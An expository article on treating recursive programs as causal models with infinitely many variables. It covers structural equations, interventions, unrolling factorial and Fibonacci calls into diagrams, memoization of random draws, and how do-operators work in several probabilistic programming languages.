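# Recursive programs as causal models with infinitely many variables

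## What a causal model is, and how a program can be one

A causal model is a mathematical description consisting of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. Epidemiologists and economists use such models to predict the effects of drugs and policies, and philosophers use them to analyse claims about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Textbook models nearly always have a fixed, finite set of variables. A recursive program, which is one that calls itself, can describe a model with infinitely many variables in a few lines of text. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and AI have produced a small literature on how to read programs in this way.

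### Three variables and an intervention

A convenient example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). A woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot feel it. On those days she eats a banana on her way to work with probability 0.9, and she gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On all other days both probabilities are 0.1. With the randomness split off into variables of its own, the model comes to three lines, in which every variable is either 0 or 1:

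```
K = U_K                        (potassium deficiency)
B = K, reversed if U_B = 1     (eats a banana)
M = K, reversed if U_M = 1     (gets a migraine)
```

Each line is a structural equation, a rule that sets the value of one variable from its direct causes. The three U's are noise variables, random inputs that no other variable in the model causes and that stand for whatever the modeller has decided to leave unexplained. U_K is 1 with probability 0.2, U_B and U_M are each 1 with probability 0.1, and the three are independent. The values of the noise variables determine the values of all the others. For example, if U_K = 1, U_B = 0 and U_M = 1, then Cheryl is deficient, eats a banana and does not get a migraine. A solution of the model is an assignment of values that satisfies every equation.

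The equals sign in these lines works like an assignment in a programming language, where the computer evaluates the right-hand side and stores the value under the name on the left. A structural equation therefore has a direction, unlike an equation in school algebra. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y, linked by y = βx + u. Algebra allows us to rearrange this into x = (y − u)/β, and a careless reader could take this to mean that the symptom causes the disease.

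A diagram of these directions has an arrow from K to B, an arrow from K to M, and no others. No path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Most of the information is in the missing arrows, because an arrow from B to M would mean only that bananas might affect migraines, while leaving it out means that they do not.

Suppose now that a colleague sees Cheryl with a banana and wants to know how likely a migraine is. Out of 1,000 mornings, Cheryl is deficient on 200, and she eats a banana on 180 of those. She also eats one on 80 of the other 800 mornings, which makes 260 banana mornings. A migraine follows on 162 of the first 180 and on 8 of the other 80, so on 170 of the 260, or about 65 percent. Keeping only the mornings that fit the observation is called conditioning. Seeing the banana raises the probability of a migraine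 because it is evidence of the deficiency.

Suppose instead that the colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana every morning, whatever she would have done otherwise. The deficiency still occurs on 200 mornings in 1,000 and produces 180 migraines, and the other 800 mornings produce 80. The total is 260 in 1,000, or 26 percent, and it would be the same if the colleague took all her bananas away. Making her eat the banana is an intervention, written do(B = 1). In the model, we replace the equation for B with B = 1 and leave the other two equations unchanged.

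The same difference shows up in the formula for the joint probabilities. The undisturbed model gives

P(K, B, M) = P(K) · P(B | K) · P(M | K).

The intervention deletes the middle factor, since B no longer depends on K. Conditioning keeps that factor, evaluates it at B = 1, and divides the product by P(B = 1) = 0.26.

Observing a variable and intervening on it sometimes give the same result. Observing a deficiency and causing one both lead to a migraine with probability 0.9, because K has no causes in the model besides its own noise, so observing K gives no information about M beyond K's effect on it. Pearl derives a more general case, a chain in which Z affects X and X affects Y. Seeing X at some value and setting it to that value lead to the same expectation for Y, since the noise in Y's equation is independent of everything that goes into X. Cheryl's bananas are different because the deficiency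 is a cause of both the banana and the migraine.

### From equations to programs

Writing Cheryl's three equations as code, with a random-number generator supplying the U's, gives a program that simulates one morning per run. Every finite acyclic causal model translates into a program of this kind, which runs once from top to bottom and stops. Tavares and colleagues (2021) state in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* that causal graphs correspond to "straight-line" programs, which have no loops or branches and therefore cannot express a model with an unknown number of variables.

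A program can match the observed data and still be wrong as a causal model. A different program could first draw B, with probability 0.26 of a banana, then draw K with the probabilities that fit that B (about 0.69 after a banana and 0.03 otherwise), and finally compute M from K as before. Its output would match every frequency in Cheryl's mornings. But under do(B = 1), this second program gives a migraine probability of 65 percent, which is false of Cheryl. The choice between the two programs is a causal assumption, because we cannot distinguish them using only mornings on which nobody intervened.

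Going beyond straight-line programs requires recursion. A recursive program calls itself, usually on a smaller version of the same problem. For example, a program can compute the factorial of 4, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, by multiplying 4 by the factorial of 3, which it computes in the same way. To stop, the program needs a base case, for which it returns an answer without calling itself again. For the factorial, the base case is 0, whose factorial is 1 by definition.

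Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, write the factorial as a causal model. Their text, with comments added after the # signs, runs as follows:

```
factorial = Model {
    n = 4                       # the number to start from
    base_result = 1             # the answer in the base case
    recurse_result = do(factorial, n=n-1).result    # a further call
    result = (n == 0) ? base_result : n * recurse_result   # pick one
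}
```

The last line is a compact "if" that sets result to base_result when n equals 0 and to n times recurse_result otherwise. The third line is more unusual. The expression do(factorial, n=n-1) makes a fresh copy of the whole model in which a new value replaces the line n = 4, and ".result" reads the value of result in that copy. In "n=n-1", the n on the left belongs to the new copy and the n on the right to the copy that makes the call, so the new copy's n is one less than the calling copy's.

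This do is the same operation that made Cheryl eat her banana. It replaces one equation and leaves the rest in place. In this notation, passing an argument to a function is an intervention on a model. The variable n has no special status as the input, so one could override recurse_result instead. For example, do(factorial, recurse_result=10).result is 4 × 10 = 40.

A computer that evaluated every line of every copy would never finish, because the copy with n = 0 also contains the third line, which calls for a copy with n = −1, which calls for one with n = −2, and so on. Lazy evaluation avoids this by computing a value only when a requested value depends on it. If we request result in the original model, where n is 4, the computer needs recurse_result, so it opens a copy with n = 3, and for the same reason it then opens copies with n = 2, 1 and 0. In the last copy the test n == 0 succeeds,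 so result takes the value 1 from base_result and the computer never evaluates recurse_result. The computer then works back up through the five copies, from n = 0 to n = 4, and gets 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24 for result.

Each line of the program is a structural equation. Each call executes the model with its own set of variables, adding another copy of the same small diagram, connected to the copy that called it. The four equations between the braces therefore describe an infinite diagram, although answering a particular question may require only a finite part of it. Randomness requires no extension to this framework, because a line can draw a random number and each copy then makes its own draw.

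This reading requires each variable to get its value only once, which ordinary programs don't guarantee. Most programming languages allow the instruction x = x + 1, for example, but as an equation it has no solution. In the factorial model, every variable gets its value exactly once within a copy, so all the lines can be true together. In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) similarly restrict the simulation programs that they compare with structural equations, so that the machine may write each variable at most once and may never erase it.

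In the causal literature, a "recursive" model is one without feedback. This meaning is unrelated to programs that call themselves. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, speaks of "recursive theories (those without feedback)", and Pearl uses the word in the same way. In the conference version of that paper, Halpern counts a model as recursive, or acyclic, if its variables can be ordered so that no variable's equation depends on a later one. Such a model always has exactly one solution, because one can solve for the variables in that order. His models have finitely many variables, so there is always a first one to start with. Cheryl's three equations are "recursive" in this sense. "Acyclic" is the safer word for a model without feedback, because it leaves "recursive" free for programs.

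### Where the idea comes from

Equations with arrows go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and Pearl gave structural causal models their modern form in the mid-1990s. Separately, around 2000, researchers in artificial intelligence began to write probability models as programs that make random choices, which is now called probabilistic programming. Avi Pfeffer and Daphne Koller published a paper on "recursive probability models" in 2000, and in 2005 Brian Milch and colleagues presented a language for models with unknown objects. In Milch's standard example, identical blips on a radar screen come from an unknown number of aircraft, so nobody can list the model's variables in advance. In 2013 the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford proposed that people represent causes as programs.

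*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) gives a precise account of what it means to intervene on a program, which Icard says had been missing. An intervention rewrites the code so that chosen variables start at chosen values and no later instruction can change them. The consequences of the intervention are whatever happens as the rewritten program runs. In one of Icard's examples, students tend not to bring pencils to an exam, and the question is whether everyone would still have been prepared if five more students had come. Adding students adds variables to the model, which a program can handle with a loop. Icard does not claim that programs capture causality better than equations do, and he thinks equations may often be more useful for explanation in science.

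In 2019, Ibeling and Icard extended both kinds of model to infinitely many variables, so a single model can contain a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft, which takes the value "undefined" if there is no such aircraft. They proved that, under suitable restrictions, the equations and the programs support the same conditional claims. Treating a program as a set of equations can therefore be more than an analogy, although not every program meets the restrictions.

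In the same year John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, reached a similar picture starting from programs. In a forum post, he proposed drawing a program's calculation as a causal diagram in which each recursive call repeats the same piece. In a later post he did the reverse and wrote causal models in the style of programs. Academic work has also continued, including Tavares and colleagues' programming language and Peters and Halpern's *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021). In *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Stein and colleagues still describe Pearl's models as "inexpressive" and want to ask causal questions about a wider range of programs. By 2024 Wentworth and Lorell were using the factorial model as a small example of how an agent might represent its whole world.

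Recursive programs are appealing as causal models because much of the world consists of repeated structure, and a modeller can describe a car or a tree once and reuse the description wherever another one appears. Wentworth and Lorell are most interested in agents that are part of the world they model, and such an agent cannot fit a full diagram of that world in its memory.

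## Unrolling a recursive program into a diagram

Unrolling a program means writing out each of its calls as a separate piece of a causal diagram. We list the variables of one call, draw the arrows between them, attach a new copy of the piece wherever a line of code makes another call, and give every variable in every copy its own name.

In Wentworth and Lorell's factorial model, one call has four variables: n, base_result, recurse_result and result. The line for result uses the other three, so three arrows lead into result. The line for recurse_result opens a new copy, which adds two arrows between calls. One runs from the caller's n to the copy's n, and the other runs from the copy's result back to the caller's recurse_result. If we number the calls from 0, starting with the outermost, and shorten the names, the model becomes

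```
n_0       = 4
n_(k+1)   = n_k − 1
base_k    = 1
recurse_k = result_(k+1)
result_k  = base_k if n_k = 0, otherwise n_k × recurse_k
```

for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The five calls from n = 4 down to n = 0 contain 20 variables. Without base and recurse, the diagram looks like this:

```
call      0        1        2        3        4        5
n         4   →    3   →    2   →    1   →    0   →   −1   →  ...
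          ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓
result   24   ←    6   ←    2   ←    1   ←    1   ←    ?   ←  ...
```

The upper row carries the argument into deeper calls, and the lower row carries the results back. No arrow leads from the lower row to the upper one, so the diagram is infinite but acyclic.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2019 post about these diagrams objected that a program with an infinite diagram doesn't terminate. Wentworth replied that the output does not depend on the whole diagram, and suggested imagining lazy evaluation at work on it. Since result in call 4 comes from base, we could write 7 or a million in place of the question mark and the factorial of 4 would still be 24. (Whether the equations below call 4 have a solution at all is a separate problem.)

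This reply works only if the chain of arguments reaches 0. Starting from n = −1, the program moves further from the base case with every call and never returns. Wentworth considers it an advantage that the diagram also covers this case. A processor stuck in an infinite loop is still running, and an engineer can observe it partway through.

### What counts as one node

The diagram has four variables per call because of how Wentworth and Lorell laid out the program. Other layouts compute the same factorials but give different diagrams. In 2020 Wentworth wrote Trace, an experimental Python library for handling computations as diagrams. *Trace*, a post on the library's design, gives the factorial five variables per call, because the test n == 0 and the product each get their own line. The library's manual, *Trace README* by johnswentworth (2020), uses only two, n and result, and puts everything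 else inside the expression for result.

The range of choices is much wider than this. Wentworth also describes a 32-bit adder, a circuit that adds two binary numbers, as 32 copies of a one-digit adder. Each copy consists of three simple gates called NAND gates and two "exclusive or" circuits, which are made of four NAND gates each. We can therefore draw the adder as 1 piece, 32 pieces or 352 pieces, and we could also draw the electronics inside each gate.

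The questions a modeller wants to ask should determine how detailed the diagram is. If the product n × recurse has no node, the modeller can't ask what would happen if only the multiplication went wrong. But a diagram with a node for every transistor would be useless to someone who only wants to know how the factorial of 4 depends on the factorial of 2.

### Naming the calls

A textbook causal model gives each variable a unique name, but in an unrolled program the name n appears once for every call. *Trace* therefore identifies a variable by its name and the copy it occurs in. For the factorial, a number is enough to identify the copy, because each call makes just one further call and the calls form a chain.

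The Fibonacci numbers need more. Each is the sum of the two before it, so a recursive program for them has the base cases fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1 and otherwise computes fib(n) as fib(n−1) + fib(n−2). Let one node stand for a whole call, with the number that the call returns as its value. Computing fib(5) then takes 15 calls:

```
fib(5)
├─ fib(4)
│  ├─ fib(3)
│  │  ├─ fib(2)
│  │  │  ├─ fib(1)
│  │  │  └─ fib(0)
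│  │  └─ fib(1)
│  └─ fib(2)
│     ├─ fib(1)
│     └─ fib(0)
└─ fib(3)
   ├─ fib(2)
   │  ├─ fib(1)
   │  └─ fib(0)
   └─ fib(1)
```

Depth no longer picks out a single call. Two steps below the top there are four calls, and two of them are fib(2).

One remedy is to name a call by its position in the tree. If L stands for the call to fib(n−1) and R for the call to fib(n−2), then one of the two fib(3) calls is LL and the other is R. Probabilistic programming languages often name their random draws this way. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) describes a translation that adds an identifier to a list each time the program enters a function, so that the list records the chain of calls leading to the current line. This chain fully determines the address of each random draw, even if the number of draws isn't known in advance. *Running Probabilistic Programs Backwards* (2014)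 starts with an infinite tree of random numbers, so even positions that the program never reaches have random numbers. For each draw, the program reads the number at that draw's position in the tree.

The alternative is to name a call by its argument. All calls to fib(3) then share one node, and the diagram for fib(5) has six nodes, fib(0) to fib(5), with eight arrows. For fib(30), the tree has 2,692,537 nodes and the shared diagram has 31. Both diagrams give the same value for every Fibonacci number, because two calls with the same argument must return the same result. But intervening on fib(3) means something different in each, since the tree for fib(5) has two nodes for fib(3) and the shared diagram has one.

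### Fresh draws and stored draws

When the program contains randomness, the choice of names also changes the probabilities. Suppose fib(1) flips a fair coin and returns 0 or 1, instead of always returning 1. The tree for fib(5) contains five calls to fib(1). If each call flips its own coin, fib(5) is the number of heads in five flips, which can be anything from 0 to 5 and is 5 with probability 1/32. If all the calls share one node, there is a single flip, and fib(5) is either 0 or 5, each with probability 1/2. The average is 2.5 in both cases, but the variance is 1.25 with separate flips and 6.25 with a shared one.

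In the diagram with separate flips, fib(4) and fib(3) have no causes in common, so they are independent. In the diagram with a shared flip, they have a common cause, as Cheryl's banana and her migraine did, and anyone who learns that fib(3) is 2 can conclude that fib(4) is 3.

Memoization means storing a function's result and reusing it, which only saves time in ordinary programs. In *Church*, which introduces a probabilistic programming language of that name, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) point out that memoization can radically change the meaning of a program that makes random choices. Their example is an expression that tests whether two coin flips are equal, which is true with probability 0.5 for ordinary flips and 1 for memoized flips.

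Under one formal definition, memoization amounts to naming nodes by argument. When the program creates the memoized function, it notionally draws a value for every argument the function could ever receive, and later calls look these values up. A real computer draws each value only when it needs it. *Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Language Anglican* (2016) describes how the Anglican language does this with a dictionary of past arguments and results. A new argument triggers a draw, and a repeated one returns the stored value until the run ends. Memoization is meant to give each object in a model a lasting property. If a program looks up the height of person 12 twice in a run, it should get the same value.

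In other models, stored draws would be a mistake. Goodman and colleagues give a random grammar in which S becomes "S a" with probability 0.2 and "T a" with probability 0.8, while T becomes "T b" with probability 0.3 and "a b" with probability 0.7. The program keeps replacing S and T until only lowercase letters remain. With fresh draws, it finishes with probability 1 and can produce sentences of any length. If the program instead stored its choice for each symbol, an S that once became "S a" would do so every time, and the program would never finish. The same would happen if T became "T b". The program would therefore run forever with probability 0.44, and otherwise it would always produce "a b a".

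*Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) also lists grammars among the models that need fresh draws. For the languages it surveys that store every draw by default, it suggests automatically attaching a unique identifier to each occurrence of a random variable, which turns one shared node into many separate ones.

Languages have settled the question in different ways. In Wentworth and Lorell's notation, every copy makes its own draws, so a modeller who wants to share a draw has to make it once, store it in a variable and pass that variable on. According to the documentation of a library on Hackage, an archive of Haskell code, memoizing a recursive function in the obvious way stores results only at the top level. Calling the coin-flipping fib(5) twice would then return the same number both times, but that number would still be the sum of five separate flips. In the language of *Probabilistic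 Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024), the programmer names each draw, and using a name twice in one run causes an error. Naming all five flips "fib(1)" would therefore cause an error instead of making them share a draw.

Church also has a second kind of memoization that, on each call, randomly either reuses an earlier result or draws a new one. The programmer sets a number that controls how often it draws again, where 0 gives ordinary memoization and infinity gives a fresh draw every time. This makes the pattern of sharing in the diagram random, which is useful for sorting objects into classes when the number of classes is unknown.

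### Arrows that exist only for some values

In the factorial diagram, result has arrows from both base and recurse, but it uses base when n is 0 and recurse otherwise. An ordinary causal diagram cannot express this, because its arrows are the same for every value of n.

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define an independence that holds only when certain variables have certain values. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows with a probability table for each variable, and this kind of independence appears as a regularity in the tables, not in the arrows. Suppose a variable copies a when a switch s is off and copies b when s is on, and all the variables are 0 or 1. The full table has a row for each of the eight combinations of s, a and b, but four rows are enough: s off with each value of a, and s on with each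 value of b. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) builds this into the definition of a network, so that the values of earlier variables determine which variables act as the direct causes of a later one. This can make the tables exponentially smaller.

In *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks*, Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) label each arrow with the condition under which it is active, and they allow infinitely many variables. In a factorial diagram labeled this way, the arrow from recurse to result would carry the label "n ≠ 0" and the arrow from base to result the label "n = 0". For a run that starts at 4, the arrow from recurse is active in calls 0 to 3 and inactive in call 4, so no active path leads from anything below call 4 to the answer. This expresses Wentworth's reply to the termination objection as a diagram.

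The labels also make it possible to draw two diagrams of the same program, one with every dependence that could occur for some values of the variables and one with only the dependences that were active in a particular run. For the factorial of 4, the diagram of the run has 15 variables and 18 arrows. It leaves out base in calls 0 to 3, where the program never used it, along with recurse in call 4 and everything below. The manual for the Trace library has a diagram of this second kind for the factorial of 3, with one box for each call. Every box except the last is a copy of the first with a different n.

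If a program stops, the diagram of its run is finite, but it covers only that run. The diagram for the factorial of 4 has too few calls for the factorial of 6. *Applications of Probabilistic Programming*, a 2015 master's thesis, gives an example in which the size of the diagram depends on chance. A program flips a coin until it gets "true", so one run might be "true" and another "false, false, false, true". Each run has finitely many flips with probability 1, but the number of flips has no upper limit, so a diagram of every possible run needs infinitely many.

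Böck and Cito (2025), in *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*, consider how much of this structure one can recover from a program's text without running it. In one of their examples, the program draws a number p between 0 and 1, then draws x, which is 1 with probability p. If x is 1, it draws y, which is 1 with probability 0.25. Otherwise it draws z, which is 1 with probability 0.75. A single line can make either of the last two draws if the program computes the variable's name, "y" or "z", before it reaches that line. The program then has three lines that make random draws but four random variables. If such a line is inside a loop, it can produce infinitely many variables.

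They solve this by counting lines instead of variables. They unroll the loops on paper into an acyclic graph of all the paths the program could take, and use it to find which earlier draws could affect each line. They prove that the program's joint probability formula is a product with exactly one factor for each line that makes a random draw, however many times the loop repeats that line. For programs without loops or computed names, this is the familiar product for a Bayesian network, with one factor per variable.

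In general, however, the factors correspond only to a Markov network, a diagram with plain links instead of arrows. One reason is that a program could draw a first and let it influence b in some runs, and draw b first and let it influence a in others. Each run has a clear direction, but a diagram of all possible dependence has arrows both ways. Losing the arrows is a serious problem for a causal model, because they distinguish causes from effects. The network is better suited to its purpose in the paper, which is to speed up the calculation of probabilities.

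The Trace library builds the diagram only as the user explores it. The user starts from the final result and steps backwards, asking at each point which expression produced a value and which variables went into it. The library makes the copy for a further call only when the user reaches that call, and fills in the new value of n. It treats an "if" as a table with entries for "true" and "false", and the value of the test selects the entry. The user can therefore reach every variable in the run, although the representation takes up about as much memory as ordinary code.

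### Symmetry

Wentworth calls these diagrams "causal DAGs with symmetry", where the symmetry is the repetition of the same subdiagram in every call.

A commenter on the Trace design post suggested a more exact definition. Each position in a set has a copy of every variable, and each arrow is described by a variable name and a shift from one position to another. For the factorial, the positions are the call numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the shifts are −1, 0 and 1. The variable n depends on the n one call earlier, result depends on variables in its own call, and recurse depends on the result one call later. The only exception is call 0, which gets its n from outside because it has no earlier call. Other sets of positions give other shapes, including grids and the infinite tree that Fibonacci needs.

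It is less clear how much symmetry rules out. Wentworth wanted to learn such diagrams from data, and he started from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers all programs that reproduce the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He proposed giving more weight to diagrams with short descriptions, where a description can be shortened only by reusing a subdiagram. He said this would differ from ordinary program length because some short programs generate graphs without repeated pieces.

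A commenter asked for an example of such a graph and doubted that the distinction mattered. He argued that repeated subdiagrams can carry out any computation, so weighting them by length would just be Solomonoff induction with a different constant added to the lengths. He mentioned Rule 110, in which one small rule repeatedly updates every cell in a row of 0s and 1s, based on the cell's own value and those of its two neighbours. Its diagram is one tiny piece repeated across a grid, yet with a suitable starting row it can run any program.

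Wentworth answered with an analogy. The digits 123123123... contain a copy of themselves, while the digits 123456789101112... can be generated by a short program but never settle into repetition. He said that any infinite diagram produced by unrolling a program is of the repeating sort. Another commenter was not convinced, and suspected that giving the repeated piece extra information to act on could turn any diagram of the other sort into a repeating one.

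The second commenter's suspicion is right for Wentworth's own digits. If each piece receives a number, writes down its digits, adds 1 and passes the new number to the next piece, then identical pieces can together write 123456789101112... The factorial's calls also have identical structure, although their values (24, 6, 2, 1 and 1) differ. Symmetry therefore describes how a diagram produces its values and doesn't limit which values a program can compute. The extra information does make the description somewhat longer, which could affect which diagram a learner prefers when it has little data. Two programs with identical output can also have different diagrams, and someone could tell the programs apart by measuring what happens inside the machine.

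## Intervening on one call, on every call, or on the source code

In Cheryl's model, do(B = 1) is unambiguous because there is only one B. An unrolled program has a copy of each variable for every call, so an intervention on "the result" must specify which copies it sets.

Wentworth's example question for such a diagram is what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11, where f is the factorial function. The run that starts from 5 contains exactly one call with the argument 3. We replace the rule for that call's result with the constant 11 and leave every other rule unchanged. The call above it then returns 4 × 11 = 44, and the outermost call returns 5 × 44 = 220 instead of 120. The calls for 2, 1 and 0 no longer affect the answer, so a lazy evaluator never evaluates them.

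We can identify a call by its argument or by its depth. "The call with the argument 3" and "the call two levels below the top" are the same call in a run from 5, but different calls in a run from 6. In the run from 6, setting the result to 11 in the call with the argument 3 gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 11 = 1,320, while setting it to 11 two levels down, where the argument is 4, gives 6 × 5 × 11 = 330. If we set the result to 11 in every call, the answer is 11 whatever number we start from, because the outermost call's result is also set.

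### Three calls to fib(2)

With Fibonacci, naming the argument isn't enough to identify a call. The tree for fib(5) has three calls to fib(2), at the positions LLL, LR and RL, where L stands for the call to fib(n−1) and R for the call to fib(n−2). Each normally returns 1, and fib(5) returns 5. Each fib(2) result is added into the final sum once, so setting one of them to 10 raises fib(5) by 9, to 14. Setting two of them to 10 gives 23, and setting all three gives 32.

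The total is 14 whichever single call we change, but the intermediate values differ. A change at RL raises one of the fib(3) calls from 2 to 11 and leaves fib(4) at 3. A change at LR raises fib(4) to 12 and leaves both fib(3) calls at 2.

In the shared diagram, all calls with the same argument use one node, so an intervention can only change all of them at once. Setting the node fib(2) to 10, for example, makes fib(3) 11, fib(4) 21 and fib(5) 32. The diagram therefore can't represent a fault in only one of the calls to fib(2).

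The right intervention depends on what the modeller wants the calls to represent. If a stray particle flips a bit while a processor is executing one call, this acts as a single-call intervention, and the answer is 14. If the processor stores the corrupted result and the other calls look it up, the answer is 32. The answer is also 32 if the question is about the function itself, as when someone prints a wrong value in a table that everybody uses.

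### What do changes in Wentworth's notation

*Logical Representation of Causal Models* by johnswentworth (2020) describes do as an operation that takes a model and returns a new one, leaving the original unchanged. P(X | do(Z = 1)) is shorthand for the probability of X in the new model, M′ = do(Z = 1, M). As in Cheryl's case, M′ differs from M only in the rule for Z.

That last point has a surprising consequence for recursive models. Suppose we want the factorial of 3 with a different base case, and we write

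```
do(factorial, n=3, base_result=2).result
```

The answer is still 6. In the new copy, n is 3 and base_result is 2, but a copy with n = 3 uses recurse_result instead of base_result. The rule for recurse_result is still do(factorial, n=n-1).result, where "factorial" refers to the original model, in which base_result is 1. The copies for 2, 1 and 0 are therefore copies of the original, and the copy for 0 returns 1.

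To change the base case in every call, we have to change the definition that the inner calls refer to:

```
factorial2 = Model {
    n = 4
    base_result = 2
    recurse_result = do(factorial2, n=n-1).result
    result = (n == 0) ? base_result : n * recurse_result
}
```

Now do(factorial2, n=3).result is 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12. Alternatively, the modeller can make the base case something that each call hands down to the next, by changing the third line of the original to

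```
recurse_result = do(factorial, n=n-1, base_result=base_result).result
```

With this line, setting base_result to 2 at the top also gives 12, because every copy takes its base_result from its caller. If a modeller expects to intervene on a variable throughout a run, it is better to write the program this way from the start.

Reaching a single inner call takes some nesting. Wentworth's question about f(5) becomes

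```
do(factorial, n=5,
   recurse_result=do(factorial, n=4, recurse_result=11).result).result
```

The inner do gives 44 and the outer one gives 220. Each deeper level needs another do, so in effect we write out by hand the part of the diagram between the top and the call we want to change.

### Blocking every write

Many programs overwrite their variables, which raises a similar problem within a single call. Take these four instructions:

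```
x := 1
y := 2 * x
x := 5
z := x + y
```

The program ends with z = 7. "Set x to 3" could mean changing the first instruction, which gives z = 11, or changing the third, which gives z = 5. It could also mean keeping x at 3 throughout, which gives y = 6 and z = 9.

Icard defines an intervention on the source code, as a procedure that turns the code of one program into the code of another. The programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write an endless tape one cell at a time, and each variable has its own cells on the tape. The procedure adds instructions at the beginning that write the chosen values to the chosen variables. Then, before each original instruction, it inserts a check on whether the current cell belongs to one of those variables. If it does, the machine carries out the instruction without changing the cell's contents, and otherwise it carries out the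 instruction as usual. The check has to happen while the program runs, because an instruction inside a loop may write to a different variable on each pass.

How much an intervention changes therefore depends on how the programmer named the variables. In one of Icard's examples, a hare starting at position 0 chases a tortoise starting at position 1. On every turn the tortoise moves forward by 1, while the hare stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps between 1 and 7 places, each distance equally likely. The race ends when the hare catches up. Each turn has its own variables, so H_1 is the hare's position after one turn and H_2 its position after two. The probability that the hare has caught up by time 2 is about 0.36. An intervention that sets H_1 to 1 lowers this to about 0.21, because the hare must then jump at least two places on its second turn, which happens with probability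 1/4 × 6/7.

If the programmer had used one variable H and overwritten it on every turn, holding H at 0 would keep the hare at the starting line for the whole race, and the program would never stop. Holding H_1 at 0 affects only one turn.

Icard's definition also covers interventions on infinitely many variables, provided that a computer can work out which variables they are and that only finitely many are set to values other than 0. Setting base to 2 in the factorial's infinitely many calls breaks the second condition. This hardly matters in practice, because for the factorial of 3 we can hold base at 2 in the four calls that the run reaches and get 12 again.

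*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) uses such interventions to interpret conditional sentences. "If A were true, B would be true" holds for a program if, after an intervention that makes A true, the program halts with B true. The "if" part must give each variable it lists one definite value. "If X or Y were 1" isn't allowed, because setting X, Y, or both to 1 would make it true, and the results might differ.

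### Rebinding every definition

OmegaC, the language that *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* introduces, has a do operator built into it. The expression y | do(x → −1) stands for the value that y would have had if x had been −1 where the program defined it. The difficulty is that y may already have a value by the time the computer reaches the do. Consider

```
let x = 0 in
let y = x in
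y | do(x → 1)
```

The answer should be 1, but in most languages the computer evaluates each definition as soon as it reaches it. It would store 0 under the name y, and changing x afterwards would not change the stored number.

OmegaC therefore stores the definition instead of the number. For every name introduced with "let", it keeps the defining expression together with the environment at that point, which is the list of names and definitions then in force. Programmers call such a pair a closure. The paper demonstrates how this works on the following program:

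```
let x = 0 in
let y = x + 1 in
y + (y | do(x → −1))
```

The computer first stores x with the definition 0 and an empty environment. It then stores y with the definition x + 1 and an environment in which x is 0. The computer now has two records of x, one at the top level and one inside the closure for y. To evaluate the y on the left of the plus sign, it looks up the closure and evaluates x + 1 in the closure's environment, which gives 1.

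For the expression on the right, the computer copies the current environment and replaces every definition of x in the copy with −1, including the one inside the closure for y. It then looks up y in this copy, computes x + 1 again and gets 0. The left-hand y is still 1 because the computer changed only the copy, so the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. If the computer had changed only the top-level x, the right-hand y would still have been 1 and the sum would have been 2.

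This gives a different default from Wentworth's notation. If we write the factorial in OmegaC and define the base case once, outside the function, then f(3) | do(base → 2) is 12. The closure for f contains the definition of base, the do operator replaces it, and every call uses the replacement. Here base is one variable that all the calls share, whereas each call in Wentworth's model has its own base_result. The rule also identifies variables by name, so taken literally it would change an unrelated variable also named x. It is safest to give different variables different names.

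### Why do is not a shorthand

Tavares and colleagues prove that no macro can implement OmegaC's do operator. A macro is a rule that rewrites an expression locally, without changing the rest of the program. Many features of programming languages can be implemented this way. If a language lacks "unless", for example, a macro can replace "unless A, do B" with "if not A, do B" wherever it occurs.

The proof uses a method that Matthias Felleisen published in 1990 for showing that a new language feature is not a macro. The method requires two expressions that behave identically in every program without the feature but differently in some program with it. If the feature were a macro, we could expand it in that program and get a program without the feature that still behaves differently depending on which of the two expressions it contains. This is impossible, because the two expressions behave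 identically in every program without the feature.

Both of the expressions in the proof take a function f and return a new function that ignores its input:

```
P  = λf. λx. (f 0)
P' = λf. (λa. λx. a)(f 0)
```

The symbol λ marks the input of a function. The function that P returns computes f(0) each time someone calls it. P' computes f(0) first, gives the answer the name a, and returns a function whose output is always a. Without do, nothing can change the value of f(0) between these two moments, so the two expressions are interchangeable. (The proof fixes the random seed, so that random numbers can't make a difference either.)

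The test program defines f as a function that ignores its input and returns the current value of a variable p. It sets p to 0, passes f to P or P', and calls the resulting function under do(p → 1). With P, the call to f happens inside the do, so the answer is 1. With P', f(0) was evaluated to 0 and named a before the do, so the answer is 0. The difference depends on the computer evaluating f(0) before passing it on, whereas a definition made with "let" could still have changed.

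The theorem rules out only local rewriting. Icard's definition inserts checks throughout a program, which no macro does. A programmer can also write an intervened copy of a program by hand, but each intervention requires a new copy.

*Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) treats intervention as an abbreviation. Its "intervene" construct takes a table of data and an acyclic causal diagram, and the language rewrites it into ordinary sampling and conditioning steps. In the paper's first example, treatment A succeeded in 81.3 percent of the patients who received it and treatment B in 83.8 percent, but doctors gave A mostly to patients with the harder variant of the disease. The construct weights each treatment's success rate within each variant by how common the variant is. It estimates that A would succeed in 13 of 15 patients and B in 12 of 15 if doctors assigned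 the treatments at random. It reports a failure when the data and the diagram don't determine the answer.

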